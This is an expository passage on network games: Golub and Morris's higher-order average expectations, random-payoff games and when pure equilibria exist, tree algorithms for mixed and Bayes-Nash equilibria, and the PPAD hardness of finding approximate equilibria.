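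Any game with private information can be turned into a network game in this way. A network game can be turned back into a game with private information only if its players divide into groups, one for each original player, and every interaction involves exactly one member of each group. The weights of the interactions must also have a finite sum, so that they can serve as probabilities. Morris found that the rule against two types of the same player meeting makes no difference for most purposes.

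Ideas about networks therefore carry over to beliefs. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if each member has at least a share p of its interactions entirely inside the group. For a group of types, this means that each member believes, with probability at least p, that the other players' types are also in the group. If an action is a best reply whenever at least a share p of a player's interactions involve only people who take it, a p-cohesive group can keep taking it whatever outsiders do. A firm invests only if its partner does so with probability at least 2/3. On the ring, the firms at the ends of any string have at most half their links inside it, so no group smaller than the whole ring can sustain investment.

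### Multiplying links by beliefs

In Morris's model, each interaction has one weight, which all its members use. For types, that weight is the probability that they occur together, so using the same weight amounts to having a common prior. Golub and Morris drop this restriction. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight that player i puts on player j, with each player's weights adding up to 1, and let $p_i(u\mid t)$ be the probability that type t of player i gives to type u of player j. Their matrix has one row and one column for every type of every player, with entries

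$$B(t,u) = w_{ij}\,p_i(u\mid t)$$

A neighbour with weight 1 whose type is u with probability one half counts as much as a neighbour with weight one half whose type is certainly u. Each row adds up to 1 because the weights add up to 1 and so do the probabilities. If players are unsure about the links, $w_{ij}$ can depend on i's type.

The matrix solves a coordination game in which players want to be close to their neighbours and to an unknown target y, which is the same for everyone. Player i's payoff is

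$$-(1-r)(x_i-y)^2 - r\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

where r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the neighbours. The best reply is $(1-r)E_i[y] + r\sum_j w_{ij}E_i[x_j]$. If s lists the action of every type and f lists every type's expectation of y, the equilibrium condition is

$$s = (1-r)f + rBs$$

Applying B only takes averages, and multiplying by r shrinks any difference between two lists of actions, so for r below 1 there is exactly one equilibrium. Repeated substitution gives

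$$s = (1-r)\big(f + rBf + r^2B^2f + \dots\big)$$

This resembles the sum over walks in games of effort, but each step now goes from one type to another. The list f gives what players expect y to be. Bf gives what they expect their neighbours to expect on average, and B²f adds another layer, and so on. Golub and Morris call these higher-order average expectations. The closer r is to 1, the more weight the later layers get.

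### Two players with two signals each

Ann makes bicycle frames and Bob makes wheels. Each wants to match both the other's output and the demand for bicycles, y, which is 1 in a strong year and 0 in a weak one. Ann believes that 80 per cent of years are strong, while Bob believes that half are. They know that they disagree. Each sees a private forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time in either kind of year, and the two forecasts' errors are independent.

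Bayes' rule gives the matrix B and the expectations f:

| Type | Ann, good forecast | Ann, bad | Bob, good | Bob, bad | Expects y to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, good forecast | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Ann, bad | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bob, good | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Bob, bad | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Solving the equilibrium equation for several values of r gives their outputs:

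| r | Ann, good forecast | Ann, bad | Bob, good | Bob, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

As r approaches 1, all four outputs approach 0.67. We can compute this number directly using the stationary weights of B, which are the weights p on the types that add up to 1 and satisfy $pB = p$. If a token moves from type to type with the probabilities in B, these weights are the long-run shares of time it spends at each type. Here they are 0.28 and 0.22 for Ann's two types and 0.32 and 0.18 for Bob's.

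Multiplying the equilibrium equation by p gives $ps = (1-r)pf + r\,ps$, so $ps = pf$. The weighted average of the actions is therefore the same for every r below 1. At r = 1, each type's action would be an average of other types' actions, so the type with the highest action could only be linked to types with that same action, and everyone would choose alike. In the limit all actions must then equal

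$$pf = 0.28(0.94) + 0.22(0.50) + 0.32(0.80) + 0.18(0.20) \approx 0.67$$

If r is exactly 1, any common action is an equilibrium, and such an arbitrary common choice is a convention. As r approaches 1, players still care very slightly about the target, and this selects one convention in the limit.

The separate layers of expectations don't converge in this example. After a good forecast, Ann expects y to be 0.94 and expects Bob's expectation to be 0.66. The next three layers are 0.76, 0.59 and 0.75. In the long run they alternate between 0.74, when the innermost expectation is Ann's, and 0.59, when it is Bob's. The equilibrium averages the layers, so it converges to 0.67, halfway between. But if Bob only wanted to match Ann and she cared very slightly about demand, both would choose 0.74. If Ann only wanted to match Bob and he cared very slightly about demand, both would choose 0.59. So when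 coordination matters most, the result can depend on which player still cares about something besides coordination.

Golub and Morris prove that the limit exists whenever there are finitely many types and every type can be reached from every other through nonzero entries of B. This condition can fail even when the network and the beliefs are each connected. For example, suppose three players on a one-way ring each watch the next one, and each has one of two signals. If all are sure that the player they watch has the same signal as they do, the types form two closed groups, whatever they believe about the player they don't watch. With infinitely many types, stationary weights may not exist.

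### When the network matters

The stationary weights of player i's types always add up to i's eigenvector centrality $e_i$. These centralities add up to 1 and satisfy

$$e_j = \sum_i e_i w_{ij}$$

so a player is central if other central players put weight on them. On an undirected network where everyone weighs their neighbours equally, centrality is proportional to degree. The middle of a star of five has a centrality of 1/2, and each of the others has 1/8.

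With a common prior, players' centrality does not affect the limit. The stationary weight of type t of player i is $e_iP(t)$, where P(t) is the prior probability of the type. When these weights are multiplied by B, the weight arriving at type u of player j is $\sum_i e_iw_{ij}\sum_t P(t)p_i(u\mid t)$. The inner sum is P(u) for every i, so the total is $e_jP(u)$, as required. The limit is then a weighted average of the players' prior expectations of y. These are all equal, so the limit does not depend on the network. If Ann and Bob both believed that 80 per cent of years were strong, both would choose 0.8 in the limit, however accurate their forecasts.

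If players share a common prior, the network does not change anyone's average action, even when r is well below 1. Taking prior expectations of the best replies shows that each player's average action is $1-r$ times the prior expectation of y plus r times the neighbours' averages, so every average equals the prior expectation of y. The links affect only how strongly each player responds to private signals.

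The network does matter if players agree about how often each combination of signals occurs but disagree about what the signals mean for y. The argument about stationary weights still works, since it used only the probabilities of signals. The limit is now

$$\sum_i e_i\,E_i^{\text{prior}}[y]$$

For example, suppose one of five firms expects demand of 0.8 before seeing any forecast and the other four expect 0.2. If the optimistic firm is at the center of a star network, the limit is 0.5. If all five firms are linked and weigh one another equally, the limit is 0.32.

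Ann and Bob don't satisfy this condition. They agree about the accuracy of the forecasts, but Ann thinks that 68 per cent of them are good and Bob thinks that half are. That is why their limit is 0.67, not 0.65, the average of their prior expectations.

In a companion paper, *Higher-Order Expectations*, Golub and Morris (2017) work out when the effects of links and beliefs separate, so that the limit is a centrality-weighted average of numbers that depend on beliefs alone. This happens exactly when there is a prior for each player, consistent with that player's beliefs after every signal, such that all these priors agree about the average of every player's expectations, expectations of expectations and so on. These need not be the players' real priors. The condition always holds with two players but can fail with three or more. For Ann and Bob, the numbers being averaged are 0.74 and 0.59.

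The limit has the same form as in a well-known model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly replace their opinions with an average of their friends' opinions, and the network always determines whose initial opinion counts most. Players in the coordination game act only once and don't learn from each other. The layers of expectation exist only in their reasoning, and private information loses its influence instead of accumulating.

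### How optimism spreads

A little optimism about others can push the limit close to the highest expectation that anyone might hold. Suppose that every type whose expectation of y is below some level $\bar f$ thinks the neighbours' expectations are, on average, at least δ higher than its own. The more optimistic types may think their neighbours' expectations are lower, but by no more than ε. If y is never negative, Golub and Morris prove that the limit is at least

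$$\frac{\bar f}{1+\varepsilon/\delta}$$

To prove this, let χ be the total stationary weight on types with an expectation of at least $\bar f$. One step through B raises expectations by at least δ when it starts from a type below $\bar f$, and lowers them by at most ε when it starts from any other type. The average change under the stationary weights is zero, so $\delta(1-\chi) \le \varepsilon\chi$, which gives $\chi \ge 1/(1+\varepsilon/\delta)$. With $\bar f$ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, χ is at least 5/6, so the limit is at least 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75, whatever the players' prior expectations.

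The guarantee depends heavily on the condition on the optimistic types. If ε were as large as δ, the guarantee would fall to half of $\bar f$. Under a common prior, χ is a weighted average of the actual probabilities of high expectations, so both conditions can hold only if high expectations are already common. When priors differ, optimistic types can determine the outcome even if they are rare.

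The direction of the links can determine whether the limit is optimistic or pessimistic. In an example from the paper, players sit in a circle, and each is sure that the neighbour on one side has a slightly more optimistic signal and the neighbour on the other side a slightly more pessimistic one. The limit is the highest possible expectation if everyone cares only about the more optimistic neighbour, and the lowest if everyone cares only about the more pessimistic one. All players have the same centrality in both networks, so no formula that weights fixed individual opinions by centrality can produce both results.

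The same equation describes the price of an asset that its owner may have to resell. With probability $1-r$ the asset pays off, and otherwise its owner must sell it to a randomly chosen group of traders. (Golub and Morris's description of the market swaps the two probabilities, but this version fits their formula.) A buyer's price is $1-r$ times the expected payoff plus $r$ times the expected resale price. When resale is frequent, slight optimism about later buyers can raise the price far above what most traders think the asset is worth. This result assumes risk-neutral traders who compete to buy, and it excludes bubbles in which the price rises only because everyone expects it to keep rising.

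### The least-informed player

If players start with different priors but agree on how accurate everyone's signals are, the least-informed player's prior can determine the limit. For Ann and Bob the weights can be calculated exactly. Let $\kappa_i$ be the gap between player i's average expectation of y in strong years and in weak years. It is 0 if the forecast is worthless and 1 if it is perfect. Each player's prior then counts in proportion to

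$$\frac{1-\kappa_i}{1+\kappa_i}$$

| Ann's forecast is right | Bob's forecast is right | Weight on Ann's prior | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 55% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 99% | 97% | 0.79 |
| 99% | 80% | 6% | 0.52 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99% | 0.80 |

In the last row, both players have excellent information, but in the limit they ignore it and follow Ann's prior, even when both have recognised that the year is weak. Bob relies almost entirely on his forecast, so his prior hardly affects any layer of expectations. Ann's prior retains a small influence on her expectations, and this influence builds up over many layers.

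Golub and Morris prove a general version for any number of players, each of whom puts some weight on every other player. Signals must be independent given the state of the world, such as a strong or a weak year. In every state, player 1 must see each possible signal with probability at least δ. Every other player must have a different signal for each state, which appears with probability at least 1 − ε in that state and at most ε in any other. The distance between the limit and player 1's prior expectation is then at most a constant times ε/δ.

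The constant is large because it grows with the number of states and types and with the inverse squares of the smallest weight and the smallest prior probability. All outputs lie between 0 and 1, but for Ann and Bob in the last row of the table, the formula guarantees only that the limit is within 32 of Ann's prior expectation. The true distance is 0.002. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Golub and Morris conjecture that if some players put no weight on others, the better-informed players' noise must be smaller still, depending on how many steps separate the types.

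When everyone is well informed, the effect also appears only if r is extremely close to 1, because people who care noticeably about the facts would still respond to them. In the last row, in a weak year when both forecasts are right, Ann chooses 0.20 at r = 0.9, not far from her own expectation of 0.04. She chooses 0.61 at r = 0.99 and 0.77 at r = 0.999.

### Three meanings of independent expectations

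Two players' expectations may be called independent because the players have separate information, because they have separate priors, or because their expectations need not match how others play. Only the last is incompatible with a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

At r = 0.5, Bob chooses 0.76 after a good forecast and 0.41 after a bad one. Ann knows this rule but not his forecast, so she expects him to choose 0.68 on average if her own forecast is good and 0.59 if it is bad. Her expectation varies because she and Bob have separate information, but under a common prior it would still be right on average.

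When players have different priors, one player's expectation of another's output can be wrong on average. Before seeing any forecasts, Ann expects Bob's output to average 0.65, while Bob expects it to average 0.59. If half of all years are strong, Bob is right. Ann knows Bob's strategy and is wrong only about how often he will see a good forecast.

If Ann instead believed that Bob ignored his forecast and always chose 0.8, she would be wrong about his strategy itself. Leonidov allows the same kind of error by letting workers hold any expectations about a strike.

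### Do players know one another's strategies?

Golub and Morris themselves see some tension in assuming an equilibrium among players with different priors, and cite work by Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. If Ann learned Bob's strategy from long experience, she should also have learned how often years are strong, and the disagreement would have disappeared.

In their coordination game, players can reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone. If all outputs lie between 0 and 1, the range of outputs that each type might sensibly choose has width r after one round of reasoning, r² after two, and so on. Bringing the width below 0.01 takes 44 rounds at r = 0.9 and 459 at r = 0.99. This defence of the equilibrium is therefore weakest as r approaches 1, where optimism and ignorance have their strongest effects.

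Other equilibrium concepts require players to know less. In a self-confirming equilibrium, as *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018) defines it, each player's action is a best reply to a belief that fits what the player observes. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but not every self-confirming equilibrium is Nash. For example, suppose two friends can share a book and learn only their own payoffs. If each buys a copy believing the other won't, each gets the payoff they expected, so neither discovers the mistake and they own two copies where one would do. If each instead waits for the other to buy, the outcome is not self-confirming, because each would notice that there was no book to borrow.

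The economists Elliot Lipnowski and Evan Sadler tied what players know to a network. In their peer-confirming equilibrium, as *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (2020) describes it, beliefs must be correct only about players in the same neighbourhood, and the players correctly and commonly believe this. For example, three friends can all share a book if any of them buys it. Ann and Bob know each other's plans, but they don't know Carol's and she doesn't know theirs. Ann and Bob can't both buy the book. But Ann and Carol may both buy it, Ann because she thinks Carol won't, and Carol because she thinks Ann and Bob are relying on her. It is also possible that nobody buys it.

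*Who Observes Whom* (FayazBakhsh and Fazli, 2026) studies what happens as such observation links are added one by one. A link from i to j means that i knows j's strategy. Everyone knows the network, the payoffs and that all players are rational. With no links, the possible outcomes are all those that reasoning alone permits. Each added link can only remove outcomes, and once everyone observes everyone, only Nash equilibria remain.

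A link restricts the player being observed more than the observer. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies. Ann wants to match and knows Bob's strategy, but Bob doesn't know hers. If Bob favoured one action, he would know that Ann would match it, so he would want to switch. He must therefore choose each action half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium. Ann is then indifferent between her actions, so she may play any strategy. If three players form a ring and each observes only the next, the reasoning may never end. In one of FayazBakhsh and Fazli's games, each round of reasoning halves the largest probability with which all three players could still be taking a certain action.

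These results suggest that the objection to equilibrium is less severe when payoffs are local. If all players know the strategies of the neighbours who affect their own payoffs, each chooses a best reply to what those neighbours actually do, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium even if everyone is mistaken about the rest of the network. With private information, however, a strategy is a rule that covers every type a player could be. If Ann watches Bob's output in one year, she learns what he does after one forecast, but she also needs to know what he would have done after the other.

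## Arbitrary payoffs: when players must randomise and how hard equilibria are to find

The strike, book and effort games all have payoffs with a convenient form. If neighbours can instead affect a player's payoff in any way, Bob may want to strike only if exactly one of his two colleagues does. A finite game with such payoffs still has a mixed equilibrium, but it may have no pure one, and even a computer may take far too long to find a mixed one.

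### Payoffs drawn at random

Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel (2014) study games with random payoffs in *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games*. Each player has two actions, and every entry of every payoff table is drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The players know the payoffs, so there is no private information. Ties have probability zero, so for each combination of neighbours' actions, one of the player's two actions is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. A player with three neighbours faces eight combinations, so eight coin flips describe which action is better for each combination.

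A given choice of actions for all n players is an equilibrium with probability $2^{-n}$, because each player's action must be the better of their two. There are $2^n$ such choices, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 on every network. The network affects only how much the number varies from game to game, with some games having several pure equilibria and others none.

On the complete graph, pure equilibria cluster little. As n grows, their number approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the probability that at least one exists approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. In *The Impact of Network Topology on Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, Dilkina, Gomes and Sabharwal (2007) simulated games on a path of 50 players and found a pure equilibrium in only about 4 per cent of them. Since the mean is still 1, those games must have about 25 pure equilibria each on average.

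Daskalakis and his co-authors also randomise the links, connecting each pair of players with the same probability. If the average degree is above 2 ln n, the chance of a pure equilibrium again approaches 0.63. If the average degree is below about half of ln n, the chance falls to zero, unless there are so few links that almost nobody has a neighbour. In a network of 10,000 players, these limits are average degrees of about 18 and 5. What happens between these limits is an open question.

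For networks with a fixed shape, Dilkina and her co-authors worked out the limits as the number of players grows:

| Network | Chance of a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Path, or a tree whose longest path keeps growing | 0 |
| Star | 0.75 |
| Two centres, each linked to everyone else | 0.68 |
| Two large groups, with every link between them | 0.63 |
| Complete graph | 0.63 |

In a star network, each outer player has one best reply to the middle player's choice of +1 and one to −1, so there are only two candidates for a pure equilibrium. Each is an equilibrium if the middle player's choice is also a best reply to the outer players, which has probability 1/2. With many outer players, their replies almost certainly differ between the two candidates, which makes the two chances independent. The probability that neither candidate is an equilibrium, and so that no pure equilibrium exists, is therefore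 about 1/4.

### Small conflicts in sparse networks

Dilkina and colleagues give an example with three players on a path, whom we can think of as workers deciding whether to strike. Bob sits between Ann and Carol. Ann wants to do the opposite of Bob, Carol always prefers to work, and Bob wants to strike if exactly one of the other two does. Because Carol works, Bob wants to match Ann, but Ann wants to differ from Bob, so no pure equilibrium exists.

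A single pair of neighbours can rule out a pure equilibrium in a network of any size. Suppose one always wants to match the other, who always wants to differ, whatever their remaining neighbours do. Then in every combination of actions, one of the two would rather switch. Daskalakis and colleagues call this "indifferent matching pennies" and use it to prove that a pure equilibrium becomes very unlikely on large networks where degrees stay bounded, such as lines and grids.

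The chance of such a conflict falls sharply as degree rises. If the two players have no other neighbours, it is 1/8. If each has one other neighbour, as in the middle of a path, it is 1/128, because all four of each player's coin flips must come out right. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, it is about one in two billion.

These pairs explain only some of the games that have no pure equilibrium. On a path of 50 players, roughly a third of random games contain such a pair, yet about 96 per cent have no pure equilibrium. The other games without a pure equilibrium must involve conflicts among three or more players, which are harder to count.

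Dilkina and colleagues attribute the failures to long chains of interaction and suggest adding shortcuts, but short distances alone do not prevent them. If a manager is linked to 100 supervisors, each of whom has one assistant, no two people are more than four links apart. Each supervisor-assistant pair is in conflict with probability 1/32, whatever the manager does, so at least 96 per cent of random games on this network have no pure equilibrium.

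Shortcuts did help in their simulations, where an average degree of six brought the chance close to 0.63 among up to 80 players. The theorem on random links implies that this would not hold in much larger networks, because six is less than half of ln n once the number of players, n, exceeds about 160,000.

For a particular game, a computer can quickly search for conflicting pairs, and finding one is enough to determine whether a pure equilibrium exists. If there are none, determining this can be much harder. Dilkina and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete even when no player has more than three neighbours, so no known method is fast on every such game.

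### Where a pure equilibrium always exists

Conflicts of this kind can't arise under complements, because nobody wants to differ from a neighbour. They also can't arise in potential games, such as the strike game with mutual influence, because every switch that benefits a player also raises a common quantity, the potential. Both kinds of game have a pure equilibrium on every network.

Under complements there may be several, and Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, examines how they are related. In his example, retold here as a strike, Ann is linked to Bob, Carol and Eve. Carol is also linked to Dave, and Eve to Frank. Each of the six strikes if more than 60 per cent of their neighbours do. There are four pure equilibria:

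- nobody strikes
- Ann, Bob, Carol and Dave strike
- Ann, Bob, Eve and Frank strike
- everybody strikes

Ann and Bob strike in both of the middle equilibria, but they cannot sustain a strike by themselves. Only one of Ann's three neighbours would be striking, so she would return to work and Bob would follow. If we combine the strikers of the two middle equilibria, everybody strikes. Neary proves that, for any two equilibria, starting with the people who strike in both and letting anyone who wants to stop do so gives the largest equilibrium below the two. Likewise, starting with everyone who strikes in either and letting others join gives the smallest equilibrium above them.

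He also shows how much the outcome can depend on who moves first. If Ann, Carol, Dave and Eve are on strike and Eve reconsiders first, she goes back to work because Frank is working, and then Ann, Carol and Dave go back one after another. If Bob and Frank reconsider first instead, both join and everybody strikes. Players reach the lowest equilibrium possible from a given starting point if they first only leave the strike, until nobody else wants to leave, and then only join. The opposite order gives the highest.

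The result for potential games still holds when players have private information. Suppose that each worker privately knows how attractive striking is, and that influence, whether positive or negative, is equally strong in both directions on every link. Each combination of types then has a potential, and the average of these potentials over types is a potential for the game in which players choose strategies. With finitely many types and actions, some pure strategy profile maximises this average, and that profile is a pure Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

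Einy and Haimanko (2022), in *Pure-strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Potential Games with Absolutely Continuous Information*, extend this to a continuum of types. They first find mixed strategies that maximise the average potential. Because the average potential is linear in each player's strategy, they can then replace the mixed strategies with pure ones, one player at a time, without lowering it. Types may be correlated, but the theorem does not cover cases such as two players who see exactly the same number from a continuum. Unlike Harsanyi's purification, the argument does not require small private shocks.

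### Finding a mixed equilibrium on a tree

To predict play in a game with no pure equilibrium, we have to compute a mixed one. Kearns and colleagues found a method for trees, which are networks without cycles. It works because once we fix one player's strategy, the branches that meet at that player no longer affect each other.

Any player can be the root. Starting at the leaves of the tree, each player sends a table to the next player towards the root. When Ann sends her table to Bob, it lists every pair of strategies for the two of them that allows everyone in her branch, including her, to play a best reply.

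The path with no pure equilibrium is a convenient test. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that Ann, Bob and Carol strike. Carol is the root, and each player gets 1 for the preferred action and 0 for the other. Ann wants to differ from Bob, so her table pairs every b below 1/2 with a = 1, every b above 1/2 with a = 0, and b = 1/2 with any a.

Bob now considers every pair of values for c and b. He enters a pair in his own table if Ann's table offers some a, called a witness, that makes b a best reply. Exactly one of Ann and Carol strikes with probability a(1 − c) + c(1 − a), and Bob prefers to strike if this exceeds 1/2. That happens when a and c lie on opposite sides of 1/2, which gives this table:

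| Carol's probability c | Possible values of b | Witness a |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Any | Any a that Ann's table pairs with b |
| Above 1/2 | 0, 1/2 or 1 | 1, 1/2 or 0 |

Carol always works, so c = 0. A second pass then runs back from the root. Bob's table allows only b = 1/2 when c = 0, and the witness recorded there gives a = 1/2 for Ann. This is the only equilibrium. If Carol always preferred to strike, the same table would give three equilibria. Bob did not need to know Carol's payoffs to prepare his table, and the tables together contain every equilibrium of the game.

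In most games such tables are too complicated to write down in full. Kearns and colleagues therefore allow only probabilities in multiples of a small step τ, and accept any reply whose payoff is within ε of the best. The result is an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching. The step size that guarantees finding one depends on the number of neighbours and not on the size of the tree, so doubling the number of players only doubles the computation.

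But with payoffs between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee requires steps of about 0.0003 on a path, and tables with about nine million entries. Kearns and colleagues used steps of 0.01 in their eight-player example. The computation also grows very fast with the number of neighbours a player has, because the method has to try every combination of the neighbours' strategies. An exact version of the method stores each table as a set of rectangles, but the number of rectangles can grow exponentially with the number of players.

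### Private types on a tree

*Computing Approximate Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Tree-Games of Incomplete Information* (Singh, Soni and Wellman, 2004) adapts the method to players with private types. The tables list pairs of rules, each rule giving one probability for each of a player's types. Fixing Bob's rule separates his branches just as fixing his probability did, because his neighbours' expected payoffs depend on his average behaviour across his types.

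The tables grow quickly with the number of types. With two actions and probabilities in steps of 0.01, a player with one type has 101 possible strategies, a player with two types has about 10,000, and a player with four has about 100 million. A table for two neighbours with four types each would have about $10^{16}$ entries.

A continuum of types can be easier to handle than four if payoffs satisfy a single-crossing condition, meaning that if the higher action is better for one type, it is also better for every higher type. With two actions, a single threshold then describes a player's whole strategy, for example "go to the party if the cost is below 0.5", so the tables are no larger than those for players without private information.

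Singh and colleagues tried this method on a game in which seven guests decide whether to go to a party. Each guest likes some neighbours, dislikes others, and has a private cost of going, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.03 and thresholds in steps of 0.5, the method found two equilibria. With steps of 0.25, it found a third. The method is guaranteed to find an approximation to every threshold equilibrium only if the steps are at most 0.0025, so there may be more.

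### What cycles do

On a ring, fixing Bob's strategy does not separate Ann from Carol, because they still affect each other through the players on the rest of the ring. Ann's table might be based on one strategy for a distant player and Carol's table on a different strategy for that same player.

One way to handle a network with cycles is to merge players until it becomes a tree. A ring turns into a path if we pair players from opposite sides. Each table then covers the strategies of two pairs, and each player in a pair must still choose a best reply. This is manageable for a ring, but on a 10-by-10 grid the obvious choice is to merge each column, and with steps of 0.01 one column has about $10^{20}$ combinations of strategies.

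The alternative is to pass tables around the cycles repeatedly in the hope that they converge. Singh and colleagues mention that Luis Ortiz and Michael Kearns found this to work in practice when there are no private types, but it isn't guaranteed to work as it is on trees.

### Networks of actions

Some games have a simple structure that a network of players does not capture. In an example from *Solving large structured games* (Jiang, 2016), people decide where to open a coffee shop, and each person's profit depends on how many others open nearby. Any player might open next door to any other, so the network links every pair of players. With 20 players and 10 locations, a full payoff table has $10^{20}$ entries for each player.

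An action-graph game uses the locations as nodes instead. The profit at a location depends only on how many shops open there, next to it and further away, not on who owns them. There are 210 ways to divide the other 19 shops among these three categories, so 2,100 numbers describe the profits at all ten locations.

*Bayesian Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) adds private types to action-graph games. Each type of each player has its own set of action nodes, and the payoff at a node depends on how many players choose the neighbouring nodes. To find a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, Jiang and Leyton-Brown treat every type as a separate player, as in the existence proof, and apply a standard method for ordinary games.

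The gain comes from computing expected payoffs faster. A program adds the players one at a time and tracks only the probability of each count, instead of going through every combination of actions. If types are independent, this takes time polynomial in the size of the description, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. If types are correlated, this holds only when the pattern of dependence is close enough to a tree. The game-theory program Gambit can solve such games, though *The Bayesian action graph game (.bagg) format* assumes independent types. Computing expected payoffs faster speeds up each step of the search, but the search may still need a very large number of steps.

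### The class PPAD

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of this search with the class PPAD rather than NP-completeness, because a mixed equilibrium always exists. The standard PPAD problem, End-of-Line, involves a huge set of points connected by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Given a point that has an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. There must be one, because the line from the given point cannot return to its start and has to stop somewhere. Following the arrows would lead to it, but the points and arrows are described by a short set of rules, which can cover more points than any computer could visit.

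A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class PPAD. Nobody has found such a method. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players if they have many actions. In games on networks, it is PPAD-hard even when each player has only two actions and few neighbours.

Proofs that equilibria are hard to find build circuits out of players. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) describes one type of circuit, called Pure-Circuit, in which each variable is 0, 1 or undecided. A NOT gate reverses its input, and an OR gate gives 1 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate copies a definite input to two outputs, and if the input is undecided, at least one output must still be definite. The gates can form loops, so solving the circuit means finding values that satisfy every gate at once. A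 player who wants to differ from a neighbour works like a NOT gate, and a player who randomises can represent an undecided value. Combining such players can produce a network game whose equilibria solve the circuit.

### How good an approximation is feasible

Even approximate equilibria can be hard to find. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, if every player chooses each action half the time, no one can gain more than 1/2 by switching, so this is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/2. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Argyrios Deligkas and co-authors proved that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every smaller ε when neighbours can affect payoffs in any way. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better approximation than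 having every player flip a fair coin.

More is possible in polymatrix games, where each neighbour adds a separate amount to a player's payoff. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) cites a proof that finding an ε-equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/12, even when each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Better methods may still be possible for ε between 1/12 and 1/2.

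The strike game without shocks belongs to this group. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026) expresses the advantage of one action over the other as a constant plus a term for each neighbour, which is how a worker compares striking and working. The hardness result therefore applies to a plant where some workers want to match their neighbours and others want to differ. For ε = 1/20, it holds even if the workers form two groups and every link runs between the groups.

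An equilibrium can be easy to find in the same plant if the payoffs have different signs. If all workers want to match one another, we can start with everyone on strike and let workers leave one at a time whenever they prefer to. This reaches an equilibrium after at most n switches, because each worker leaves the strike at most once. If the workers instead form two teams, with links only between the teams and one side of each link gaining what the other loses, *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) notes that linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

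Private shocks help too, but only if they are large. Suppose payoffs before shocks lie between 0 and 1, and choice is logistic with parameter β, which is smaller when shocks are larger. A worker's neighbours can together change the payoff gap between the two actions by at most 2, and the slope of the logistic curve is at most β/4. If β is below 2, applying the equilibrium equation repeatedly therefore shrinks any error and leads quickly to the only equilibrium, whatever the network.

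When β is large, an equilibrium with shocks is nearly an equilibrium without them. A worker who would lose z by taking the worse action takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta z})$, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{z}{1+e^{\beta z}} \le \frac{0.28}{\beta}$$

Once β reaches about 3.4, this is below 1/12, so a fast way to compute the equilibrium with shocks would also solve the PPAD-hard problem without them. At this β, the difference between a worker's two shocks has a standard deviation of 0.53, more than half the range of the payoffs. Even private shocks this large therefore do not make equilibria easy to find on every network.

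### When some players may be wrong

Finding an approximate equilibrium may remain hard even if a small share of the players can choose badly. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture implies that, for some fixed ε and some fixed share of players, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies at which everyone outside that share is within ε of a best reply, even with two actions, three neighbours and separate influences. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which OpenAI reports a proof of the conjecture.

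The share of gates allowed to fail cannot be very large in the circuits behind such proofs. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that a standard type of circuit with approximate arithmetic becomes solvable in polynomial time once more than a fifth of its gates may fail. For Pure-Circuit problems in which each variable feeds exactly one gate, the limit is at most an eighth.

The estimate of the worst-case search time depends on another conjecture, ETH for PPAD, under which End-of-Line needs nearly exponential time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) combines the two conjectures to show that with m players on each side of a two-group network, finding strategies that satisfy most players takes roughly $2^m$ time, up to smaller factors in the exponent. The OpenAI preprint concerns a version in which the circuits grow only slightly faster than the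 original problem. If its proof is correct, this estimate depends on ETH for PPAD alone.

These results concern worst-case networks. A particular plant's equilibrium is easy to compute if its network is a tree, its shocks are large or all its workers want to match. Where none of these conditions holds, if no fast procedure finds the equilibrium, no fast process of learning or adjustment can reliably lead the workers to it either.

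## Very large and infinite networks

A finite game always has a mixed equilibrium, even when no fast method can find it. Economists also study networks with infinitely many players, because an endless line of workers is often easier to analyse than a long line with two ends. An equilibrium exists on such networks if each player has finitely many neighbours and actions. With a continuum of types, an equilibrium may not exist in any usable form. In the known counterexamples, the types form an infinite network in which each type's payoff depends on only a few other types.

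### Infinitely many players, each with a few neighbours

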